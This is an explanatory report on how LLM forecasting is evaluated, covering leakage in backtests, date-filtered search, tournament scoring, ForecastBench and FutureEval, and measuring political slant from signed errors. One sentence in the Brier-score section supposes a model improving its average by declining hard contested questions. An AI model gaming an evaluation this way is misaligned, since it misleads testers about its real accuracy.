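*Leakage* is any route by which information about the outcome reaches the model before it forecasts. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a small leak is enough to spoil a test. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times the original, and the Brier penalty, which squares the error, is (1 − w)² times the original. For example, if a model without leaked information would give 40% to an event that then happens, its penalty would be 0.36. If a half-remembered headline moves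 the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, but removing the outcomes from one copy's version. On questions whose outcomes were stated in 64 documents, the copy that saw the outcomes had a Brier score 0.063 better than the other's. The gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage therefore helps most with surprising events that the press covered heavily, and many contested political questions are about such events.

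### Prospective tests and backtests

In a *prospective test*, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, so neither the model nor the testers can know the answers. The disadvantage is that testers must wait for the results. The question about inflation in 2027 will have no answer until January 2028, and the model may no longer be available by then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page already lists that model, released in June 2026, as "legacy", with availability guaranteed only until June 2027.

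A *backtest* uses questions that have already resolved and asks the model to forecast as if from an earlier date, so scores are available the same day. The safest version uses only events from after the model's training cutoff, but there are fewer and fewer of these. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) observed that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates and that newer models were replacing old ones sooner. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, its newest model, which leaves about five months of events to ask about in early December. Testers comparing several models can only use events from after the latest cutoff among them. The short window also limits testers to short-range questions, which may be a poor guide to how a model handles longer-range ones.

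Some researchers have tried to enlarge the supply by asking about older events and telling the model to ignore what happened. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on events from before and after their cutoffs, but it closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

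Models' worse scores on later questions do not seem to be due only to those questions being harder. Li and colleagues compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered and GPT-5.1's did not. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, but it did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose answers neither model could have known. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem, because nearly all of it avoided mentioning later events even though the forecasts benefited from them.

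### Wrong cutoffs and later training

Developers publish cutoff dates mainly to warn users about stale answers, and the dates do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues asked a GPT-4o model with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and its answer identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. They caution that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

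*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimated cutoffs by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for sudden drops in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023. OpenAI's stated cutoff was about ten months later, and the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell in February 2023 and again, much more steeply, in December 2024, close to its official cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may reflect different stages of training.

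In both cases the model had less information about recent events than its official date implied, which does not cause leakage. Even when a model's average accuracy drops, its training data may still include a few famous later events, such as the result of an election.

A model can also gain later knowledge after its main training run. Developers train models further on examples and human ratings, which they may collect months later. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a reason to ask only about the future. System prompts can also supply later facts. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt for Anthropic's chatbot reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

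The release date is a safer limit than the training cutoff, because no developer can train on events that have not happened. This works best for open models, whose files anyone can keep. If a company runs the model on its own servers, testers have to trust that the company has not changed the model or the system prompt since release.

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, then compared the earlier half of the period with the later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, although none of the answers could have been in their training data. They did better because that data contained more about the circumstances of events soon after their cutoffs.

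Zhang and Stadie instead looked for a sudden jump at the cutoff itself, or compared the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. They found one clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found nothing significant in five other models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check, although their tests could have missed small leaks.

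### Search results from the future

Many forecasting systems search the web, and people who backtest them usually limit the search to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on about 390 resolved questions. Google still returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. The figures rise to 71% and 81% if pages with strong hints are also counted.

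They describe four ways this happens:

- **Edited pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 passed a 2021 filter but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article appeared beside a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

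El Lahib and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer.

Leaks through search ranking are harder to fix. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the results restricted to before 2020, and got pages about American politics. Nobody had a special reason to connect that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A model reading those results would learn something about the future even if every page dated from before 2020.

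In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided the problem by saving search results while the questions were still open. They then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. With date filters on, the results from one search service, Exa, all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 using those results and 0.224 using results that another service had returned while the questions were open.

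Better filters reduce leaks. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break a model's explanation into separate claims and weight each one by how much it moves the forecast. For questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, where leaks could come only from search, claims using information from after the forecast date carried 17% to 19% of the weight. Checking every claim and discarding those that used later information cut that to between 3% and 4%. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, had a second model inspect search results before the forecaster saw them, and an audit found leaks in 1.37% of the results that remained. But filters can also distort a test. If an early report pointed the wrong way and its publisher later corrected it, the filter removes the whole page, so the model never sees misleading evidence that forecasters had to weigh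 at the time.

### Questions written with hindsight

The existence of a question can reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a 2025 backtest that reuses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. A model can infer from the 2025 test date that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. They found that at least 3.8% of questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

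Questions that researchers generate from old news articles are worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model to spot patterns in the wording of such questions, without giving it any news. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. It got 55% right on ordinary questions from Metaculus.

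Hindsight can also bias the choice of questions on political subjects. A tester who knows how last year turned out may, perhaps without meaning to, choose questions that one party's supporters got right. Even if the model has never seen the answers, this selection can make it look politically slanted or hide a real slant.

### The FiveThirtyNine episode

Several of these faults came up in a dispute in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot that combined GPT-4o with web search. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of forecasters. The developers claimed it beat experienced individual forecasters and roughly matched crowds of them.

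Critics soon objected to the backtest. One of the developers' examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader searched for the subject, limiting results to before October 2023, and the top result was an article dated 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier forecasting system, pointed out that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the House at the end of October 2023, although the developers had assumed its training data ended before then. Halawi ran their code on 324 newer questions and got a Brier score of 0.195, much worse than the crowd's 0.141.

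The developers' system filtered articles by date and also discarded those that obviously contained later information. Halawi's result does not show which fault mattered most, or whether the new questions suited the bot less well, but it was good reason not to accept the original claim. Metaculus offered to pay the running costs of any bot tested on open questions. Paleka and colleagues published their list of faults the following year, but conceded that they could not prove the faults had inflated earlier results. Live tests, such as ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, now carry more weight than backtests in claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters.

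### When an outdated model looks slanted

On political questions, keeping the outcomes out of a model's training data can also make its errors look like political slant. Data that ends in June 2026, for instance, cannot include the results of that November's US midterm elections. If the model's forecasts don't account for a change of government, many of them will be wrong in the same direction.

Suppose two parties have equal chances of winning an election. A tester writes 100 questions about events that Party A would call successes, each with an 80% chance of happening if Party A wins and a 20% chance if Party B wins. A model whose training data ends before the election should answer 50% every time. Party A wins, and 80 of the events happen. The model's Brier score is 0.25, and its forecasts were 30 points too low on average, so it appears biased against Party A.

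A second model assumed Party A would win and answered 80% to every question. It scored 0.16 and appears to have no slant, but it would have scored 0.52 if Party B had won. Paleka and colleagues warn about such hidden common causes, which let a lucky partisan guess beat an honest forecast. Adding more questions doesn't help if they all depend on the same election.

Models can also give outdated answers even when they have newer information. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform of its administrative map. Most models that knew about the reform still answered from the old map unless the question mentioned the change. A model might know that a new president has taken office and still forecast as if the old policies were in force.

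No study appears to have measured how much apparent political slant comes from outdated knowledge, but testers could separate the two. They could ask each question twice, the second time with a short, dated list of the elections and policy changes since the model's cutoff. If the slant disappears, the model was probably just out of date. Real bias is more likely if the slant remains, though the model may also have failed to use the list. Testers could also repeat the test after power changes hands in the other direction. Errors from outdated knowledge should then reverse, while a model that favours one party should still favour it.

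### Remedies and their costs

**Same-day forecasts.** If every model answers on the same day, before the events, none can have seen the outcomes. Karger and colleagues release 1,000 questions to AI teams only 24 hours before the forecasts are due, which leaves little time to game the test. Scorers must wait for the outcomes, and they can use the questions only once, because a model released next year cannot take this year's test on equal terms. Same-day forecasts also don't correct for staleness, because models that answer on the same day may have training cutoffs a year apart.

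Giving the models live web search brings them up to date but also lets them copy the odds from a betting site. The score then reflects the bettors' judgement, and a slanted model could pass by repeating their odds.

Testers can instead give every model the same saved evidence. ForecastGym does this with 150 questions from betting sites, saving new search results every two days and hiding any that show the market's price. Tao and colleagues found little difference between models given the same evidence. Three of the four scored between 0.217 and 0.220, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.244. Without evidence, all four did worse than answering 50% to every question. Tests without evidence may therefore reveal little about a model's judgement on fast-moving questions like these.

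The drawback is that somebody has to choose the evidence. Switching between search services changed one model's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst models. On a political question, supplying evidence mainly from newspapers on one side could make every model look slanted. It would also hide any slant in how a model chooses its own sources.

Comparing only models whose training data ends at about the same time makes it less likely that one model's data covers an election and another's doesn't. It also leaves fewer models to compare and excludes many comparisons between old and new versions. Because official cutoffs can be misleading, testers should first check them by asking each model factual questions about recent political events.

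A sceptic could reasonably accept a set of questions as unseen if the testers followed these rules:

1. **Publish first.** Put the questions, the resolution sources and the scoring formula on public record before any outcome is known. Drop questions later only under rules published at the same time.
2. **Make both answers checkable.** Use only questions for which a yes and a no could each be confirmed by the scoring date.
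3. **Fix the models.** Test only models released before the questions were written, and record the exact version, settings and system prompt of each.
4. **Collect all forecasts within 24 hours.** Lodge them with an outside party before the first question resolves.
5. **Ask with and without evidence.** Turn off live search. Ask each question once with no evidence and once with a pack saved that day, which lists recent elections and policy changes and leaves out betting odds and other people's forecasts.
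6. **Report what each model knew.** Give its official cutoff, its release date and its answers to questions about recent political events. Compare slant only between models that know about the same changes of government.
7. **Repeat under another government.** Treat a lean that appears in only one political period as provisional.
8. **Keep backtests separate.** Use them to develop the method, and never mix their scores with the prospective results.

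## How forecasting tournaments compare forecasters

Psychologists were scoring forecasts on disputed political subjects long before anyone tried it with language models. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. The extent of their disagreement made it unclear what qualified them as experts.

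Vague wording protects analysts from being proved wrong. An analyst who says that a policy "might" lead to war could mean a chance of 10% or 90%. If no war comes, the analyst can say that it nearly happened or is still coming. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue that tournaments remove these defences because everyone has to give a probability that a defined event will happen by a fixed date. They also wanted rival camps to make "reputational bets", agreeing on a test beforehand and promising to adjust their confidence according to the result.

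Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a dispute among psychologists about unconscious racial bias. Expert witnesses have told American courts that this bias is so pervasive that organisations can hardly comply with equal-opportunity law unless managers have numerical goals to meet. Other psychologists doubt that measures of unconscious bias predict much. In 2009, Tetlock and a colleague proposed that both camps state the effect sizes they expected before anyone ran the experiments. Either camp could play down one loss, but Tetlock and colleagues thought repeated losses would be harder to explain away.

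### From anonymous experts to superforecasters

Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists on topics including the stability of multi-ethnic states, growth in emerging markets and the risk of war. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those who most disliked leaving a question open were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts in their own field and to resist admitting mistakes. But the specialists' reputations were not at stake, because Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part.

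In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a tournament in which five research programmes competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. IARPA chose more than 200 questions, on topics from oil prices to clashes in the East China Sea, and ranked the competitors by Brier score. Moore and colleagues' finding that forecasters were overconfident by only about 3% comes from this tournament.

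The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other programmes by 40%. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made on 199 events over two years. The participants were more intelligent and knew more about politics than the general population, so the results may not hold for everyone.

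The project randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions, so it could estimate what made them accurate. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and having them work in teams or bet against each other improved it by about another 10%. The largest gain, about 35%, came from a better way of combining the forecasts, which involved moving the combined probability further from 50%, since people who each know part of the evidence tend to be more cautious than one person who knew all of it would be.

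Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the second year, the average of their forecasts beat the goal IARPA had set for the fourth year. Their accuracy didn't fall back towards the average from one year to the next, as it would have if they had just been lucky. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that they forecast events 400 days away about as well as ordinary participants forecast events 80 days away.

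Tetlock also described a question on which political loyalties interfered with forecasting. Forecasters had to predict whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. Some read this as asking whether Israel had killed Arafat, and answered no. The best superforecasters thought of several other ways polonium could have got into the body, and gave a higher probability to investigators finding it. The investigators did find evidence of polonium. That was enough to score the forecasts, but it didn't establish that Israel or anyone else had poisoned him.

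### Whether forecasting makes people more moderate

In 2019, Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether tournaments also change people's political views. Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* reproduces their hypothesis that people who have to think critically about their own beliefs become more moderate and come to see their opponents as more moderate too.

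The results of a two-year tournament on US domestic events supported this, according to a summary by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. People who made forecasts had less polarised policy preferences than people who did not, and described both their own political attitudes and the other side's as more moderate. But if people chose for themselves whether to forecast, their moderation may have come first, because people with moderate views are probably more willing to spend two years quantifying their uncertainty.

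A later undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, co-supervised by Tetlock, doesn't resolve this. *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments on Human Welfare* (Chen, 2023) analysed forecasts by 518 members of the public on trends such as carbon dioxide levels, American poverty and armed conflict. After forecasting alone, each person saw forecasts and reasons attributed to five teammates, which the researchers had adapted from experts' answers. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see teammates who broadly agreed with one another or teammates who held diverse views.

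Seeing diverse views didn't make people significantly more accurate. After the tournament, people who had seen similar views gave conservatives an average warmth rating of 46.3 out of 100, compared with 40.4 among those who had seen diverse views. The similar-views group also rated liberals and moderates more warmly, but those gaps could easily have been due to chance. Chen had no ratings from before the tournament and no group that did not forecast, so the study cannot show whether forecasting made anyone more moderate. The results give some reason to doubt that exposure to a wide range of opinions is the part of a tournament that helps.

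There is little evidence that tournaments calm political arguments. The case for testing AI models this way doesn't depend on that effect, because a chatbot has no reputation to protect. Testers mainly need a fair way to compare forecasters.

### Why raw Brier scores mislead

Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Some events are much harder to predict than others, and even a perfect forecaster gets a bad score on coin flips.

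Suppose a test has easy questions, where the true chance of a yes is 5%, and hard ones, where it is 50%. Forecaster A always gives a probability that is ten percentage points too high. Forecaster B always gives the true probability but answers mostly hard questions.

| | Expected Brier score, easy questions | Expected Brier score, hard questions | Questions answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
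| Forecaster A | 0.058 | 0.26 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.098 |
| Forecaster B | 0.048 | 0.25 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.210 |

B is better on both kinds of question, but A's average score looks more than twice as good. An AI model could gain the same advantage by declining to answer contested questions, if those were the hard ones.

The usual remedy is to subtract, on each question, the score of a reference forecaster who answered every question. If the reference always gives the true probability, A scores 0.01 and B scores zero, which puts them in the right order. The reference can be a single opponent, the average of all competitors or the price on a betting market.

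A relative score can't reveal a mistake that a model shares with its reference, because the subtraction removes it. In a test of political slant, for example, ten models that all overestimate a president's chances by the same amount will look equally good when scored against each other.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, whose designers include Tetlock, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Each round now has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from templates and regularly updated data from ACLED (armed conflict), FRED and DBnomics (economic statistics), Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia. The other half are *market questions* from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or post probabilities for them.

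ForecastBench's main leaderboard is open to systems that search the web, combine several models or have had extra training. Entrants must answer at least 95% of the questions, and ForecastBench enters a forecast of 50% for any they skip, so they don't benefit from skipping hard questions.

On market questions, the reference forecaster is the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed the calculation from the benchmark's public code and data. The superforecasters' score is worked out as follows:

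1. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of market questions, of which 57 have resolved. The Brier score of their median forecast on those 57 is 0.0830.
2. The market prices on the day the forecasts were due score 0.1003 on the same questions.
3. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives −0.0173. The superforecasters did better than the market.
4. The market's average Brier score on all of the benchmark's market questions was 0.0769 in August 2026. Adding this gives 0.0596, an estimate of what the superforecasters would have scored on the whole pool.
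5. To turn this into an index where higher is better, ForecastBench takes the square root, subtracts it from 1 and multiplies by 100. The result is 75.6. A perfect forecaster would get 100, and one who always said 50% would get 50.

The fourth step assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market would be the same on other questions, but forecasters generally do better relative to the market on questions where the market does badly. Dominus found that allowing for this changed the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

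The index is hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' published figure for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The average in the fourth step had risen because the market did worse on the questions added to the pool between those months. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173.

### FutureEval

Metaculus runs a second contest, FutureEval, in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete against ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. Unlike ForecastBench, FutureEval collects new human forecasts each season.

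In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The questions included what the average US petrol price would be in April and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period and could not see what the professionals had said.

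Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with the team of professionals. It picks the bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so that a bot can't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used to compare the teams. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The comparison uses a relative version of the log score. If the event happens, the bots' score is

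100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

and if it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities that each team gave to "no". Suppose the bots say 60% and the professionals 75%. If the answer is yes, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −22. If it is no, they score 100 × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = +47. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

Most entries in both contests are elaborate systems, so it is hard to judge any single chatbot from their results. FutureEval has a more useful comparison. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own, most of which differed only in the language model they used. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort came first with an average score of 11.3 against the others, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9, but the gap was smaller than the margin of error. In all eight pairs Metaculus tested, a model did better with more reasoning than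 with less.

Even this comparison depends on the prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Every model gets this advice. It is sensible for accuracy, but it lowers the probability of any major change, including changes that only one political camp expects. A tester looking for political slant would therefore want to know how each model forecasts without it.

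### Whether AI has caught up

*Superforecasters on ForecastBench.* Claims that AI systems match superforecasters date back to at least November 2025, when *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported ForecastBench results that were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, agreed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably matched them.

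The best of them came from Cassi AI, whose system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. A test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would put the superforecasters at least this far ahead 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

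These figures are consistent with equal performance but do not prove it. The Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. So the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and that estimate becomes less reliable every month. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time the institute had seen an AI system do so.

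Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. The company would lose business if customers decided that AI was just as good, but some of its objections are strong. The 2024 baseline came from people working largely alone who hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also complained that some of the "market questions" were really about looking up data. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

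The human baseline has an advantage too. A reader of an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute complained that it compared single models with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This matters less for a system like Cassi's, which combines several models.

The latest FutureEval results, published on 1 December 2026, avoid the problem of an old baseline. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that professional forecasters beat the bot team by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, that gap is equivalent to assigning the actual outcome a probability of 59.8% instead of 60%.

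| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment's reply in July cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but these later results make that evidence out of date. The best individual people may still be ahead of the best individual bots. Professionals took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team made it much worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

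About a hundred questions per season is also too few to show that the two teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. Even fewer questions are politically contested, since politics, geopolitics and elections are only three of the contest's 17 categories. One team could be noticeably worse on contested questions even if the two were equal overall.

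AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. On 20 August, they held five of the top ten places in the summer competition, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies involved, compares such results to exhibition matches and would not conclude from them alone that AI has equalled human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

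The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline. As of early December, no results from it appear to be public. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people. Alexander put general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

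Together, the results make it likely that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as very good human forecasters on short-range questions. It is less clear how they achieve this.

### The price in the prompt

The text of each market question on ForecastBench includes the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. If Polymarket gave an event a 36% chance that day, every forecaster sees that figure. A system can therefore get a respectable score by repeating these prices.

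This applies to people too. The superforecasters also saw the prices in 2024, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

Dominus used 423,396 resolved forecasts to test how many forecasters beat the market. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better. These counts include a correction for the number of tests, because without it some entries would seem to beat the market by luck.

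The comparison is slightly harder on forecasters than it sounds, because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question text and somewhat more accurate. Dominus therefore also calculated the index score a forecaster would get by copying the older price, which was 70.9. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better.

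Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the newer price. Neither result is significant after correction for 527 tests, but Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two entries because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is a reasonable argument, although the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), from a little-known group, Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion about language models over 25 rounds. It also found that superforecasters added far more information than the models did, but that finding was again based on one round.

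Many systems score worse than the market price, which they could have copied, probably because they adjust it and their adjustments make the forecasts worse on average. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, so an adjustment could improve the forecast only slightly but could worsen it a lot.

ForecastBench's own baseline models provide the clearest evidence of how much seeing the market price helps. On identical questions, their median index score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always forecasting 50%. These models lack the tools that the leading systems use, so the result doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without the price, but it fits Tao and colleagues' finding that models without any evidence did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

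Evidence that the leading systems copy market prices is suggestive at best. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Dominus found that 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard were within half a percentage point of the market price. But a good forecaster will often agree with a good market, and Dominus says that this resemblance doesn't show how a system reached its answer.

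In a different test, described in Good Judgment's reply, the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. The system did about as well as the market. It had found market-based trackers by itself and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on them.

Relying on the market is sensible for anyone who wants an accurate forecast. Tetlock conceded in 2015 that superforecasters had not been shown to beat large, active markets reliably. But a model's reliance on the market undermines the use of its forecasts to test for political slant. Suppose that an event has a 40% chance and the market price is also 40%. A politically slanted model that hasn't seen the price forecasts 70%, so its expected Brier score is 0.09 worse than the market's. If the model sees the price and gives it nine-tenths of the weight, it forecasts 43%,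 and its expected score is only 0.0009 worse. The slant is as strong as before, but its effect on the score is a hundred times smaller, and no ordinary test would detect it.

That hidden slant could still affect the model's other answers. If a user asks whether last year's tariffs reduced factory employment, the model has no price to copy and has to interpret the evidence itself. Its good forecasting score would be a poor measure of how well it does that.

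A model that defers to the market also copies its mistakes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. If bettors lean towards one camp on a disputed question, a model that copies them will too, and scoring it against the market price will hide the error.

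The rule against betting odds in the evidence pack should therefore cover the question text too. Testers can still compare the model's forecasts with the odds afterwards. A model that came close to the odds' accuracy without having seen them would have shown skill, but one that had seen them would need to be more accurate than the odds, over enough disputed questions to rule out luck.

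## Measuring political slant from forecasting errors

A model that forecasts well without seeing any betting odds can still lean towards one political camp. *Political slant* here means forecasting error that leans consistently towards outcomes one camp would cite in its favour, even if that camp doesn't welcome them. For example, opponents of a Republican president don't want high inflation, but they would cite it as evidence against the president's tariffs, so a model that keeps overestimating inflation under that president leans left.

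Overall scores can completely hide political slant. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to each of 200 events, half of which would support the left's account of the world and half the right's.

| Events | Forecast | Share that happened | Forecast minus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 favouring the left | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| 100 favouring the right | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| All 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

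The model is perfectly calibrated over all 200 events, but its forecasts were ten points too high for the left's events and ten points too low for the right's. Its Brier score is 0.24. A model that assigned 50% to the left's events and 70% to the right's would have scored 0.23, so the slant adds only 0.01. Switching search services changed one model's score on ForecastGym by four times as much. A slant raises the Brier score by the square of its size, so a five-point slant would add only 0.0025.

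Standard measures of calibration don't show the direction of error either. A model with an average calibration error of five points might be guessing too high, too low or a mixture of both (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026, *OptimismBench*).

### Keeping the sign

The *signed error* of a forecast is the forecast minus the outcome. A forecast of 60% has a signed error of +0.6 if the event doesn't happen and −0.4 if it does. The Brier score squares this number, which removes its sign.

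*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) averaged the signed errors of three older models on 568 Metaculus questions. The results were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so all three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models probably knew some of the answers. Spiro argues that this would make the measured lean smaller, since a model that remembers an outcome makes almost no error.

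A lean towards yes isn't political, but it can look political if most of the questions ask about events that favour one side. Testers can remove it by averaging the signed errors separately for each camp's events:

slant = (average error on the left's events − average error on the right's events) ÷ 2

A positive result means that the model leans left. In the 200-question example, the slant is (0.10 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10, or ten points. A general tendency to say yes raises both averages equally, so it cancels out. This tendency would not cancel out if the testers counted errors towards the left as positive and errors towards the right as negative, then averaged all 200 errors together. With 150 questions about the left's events and 50 about the right's, a model with Gemini's 14-point lean towards yes would appear to lean seven points left.

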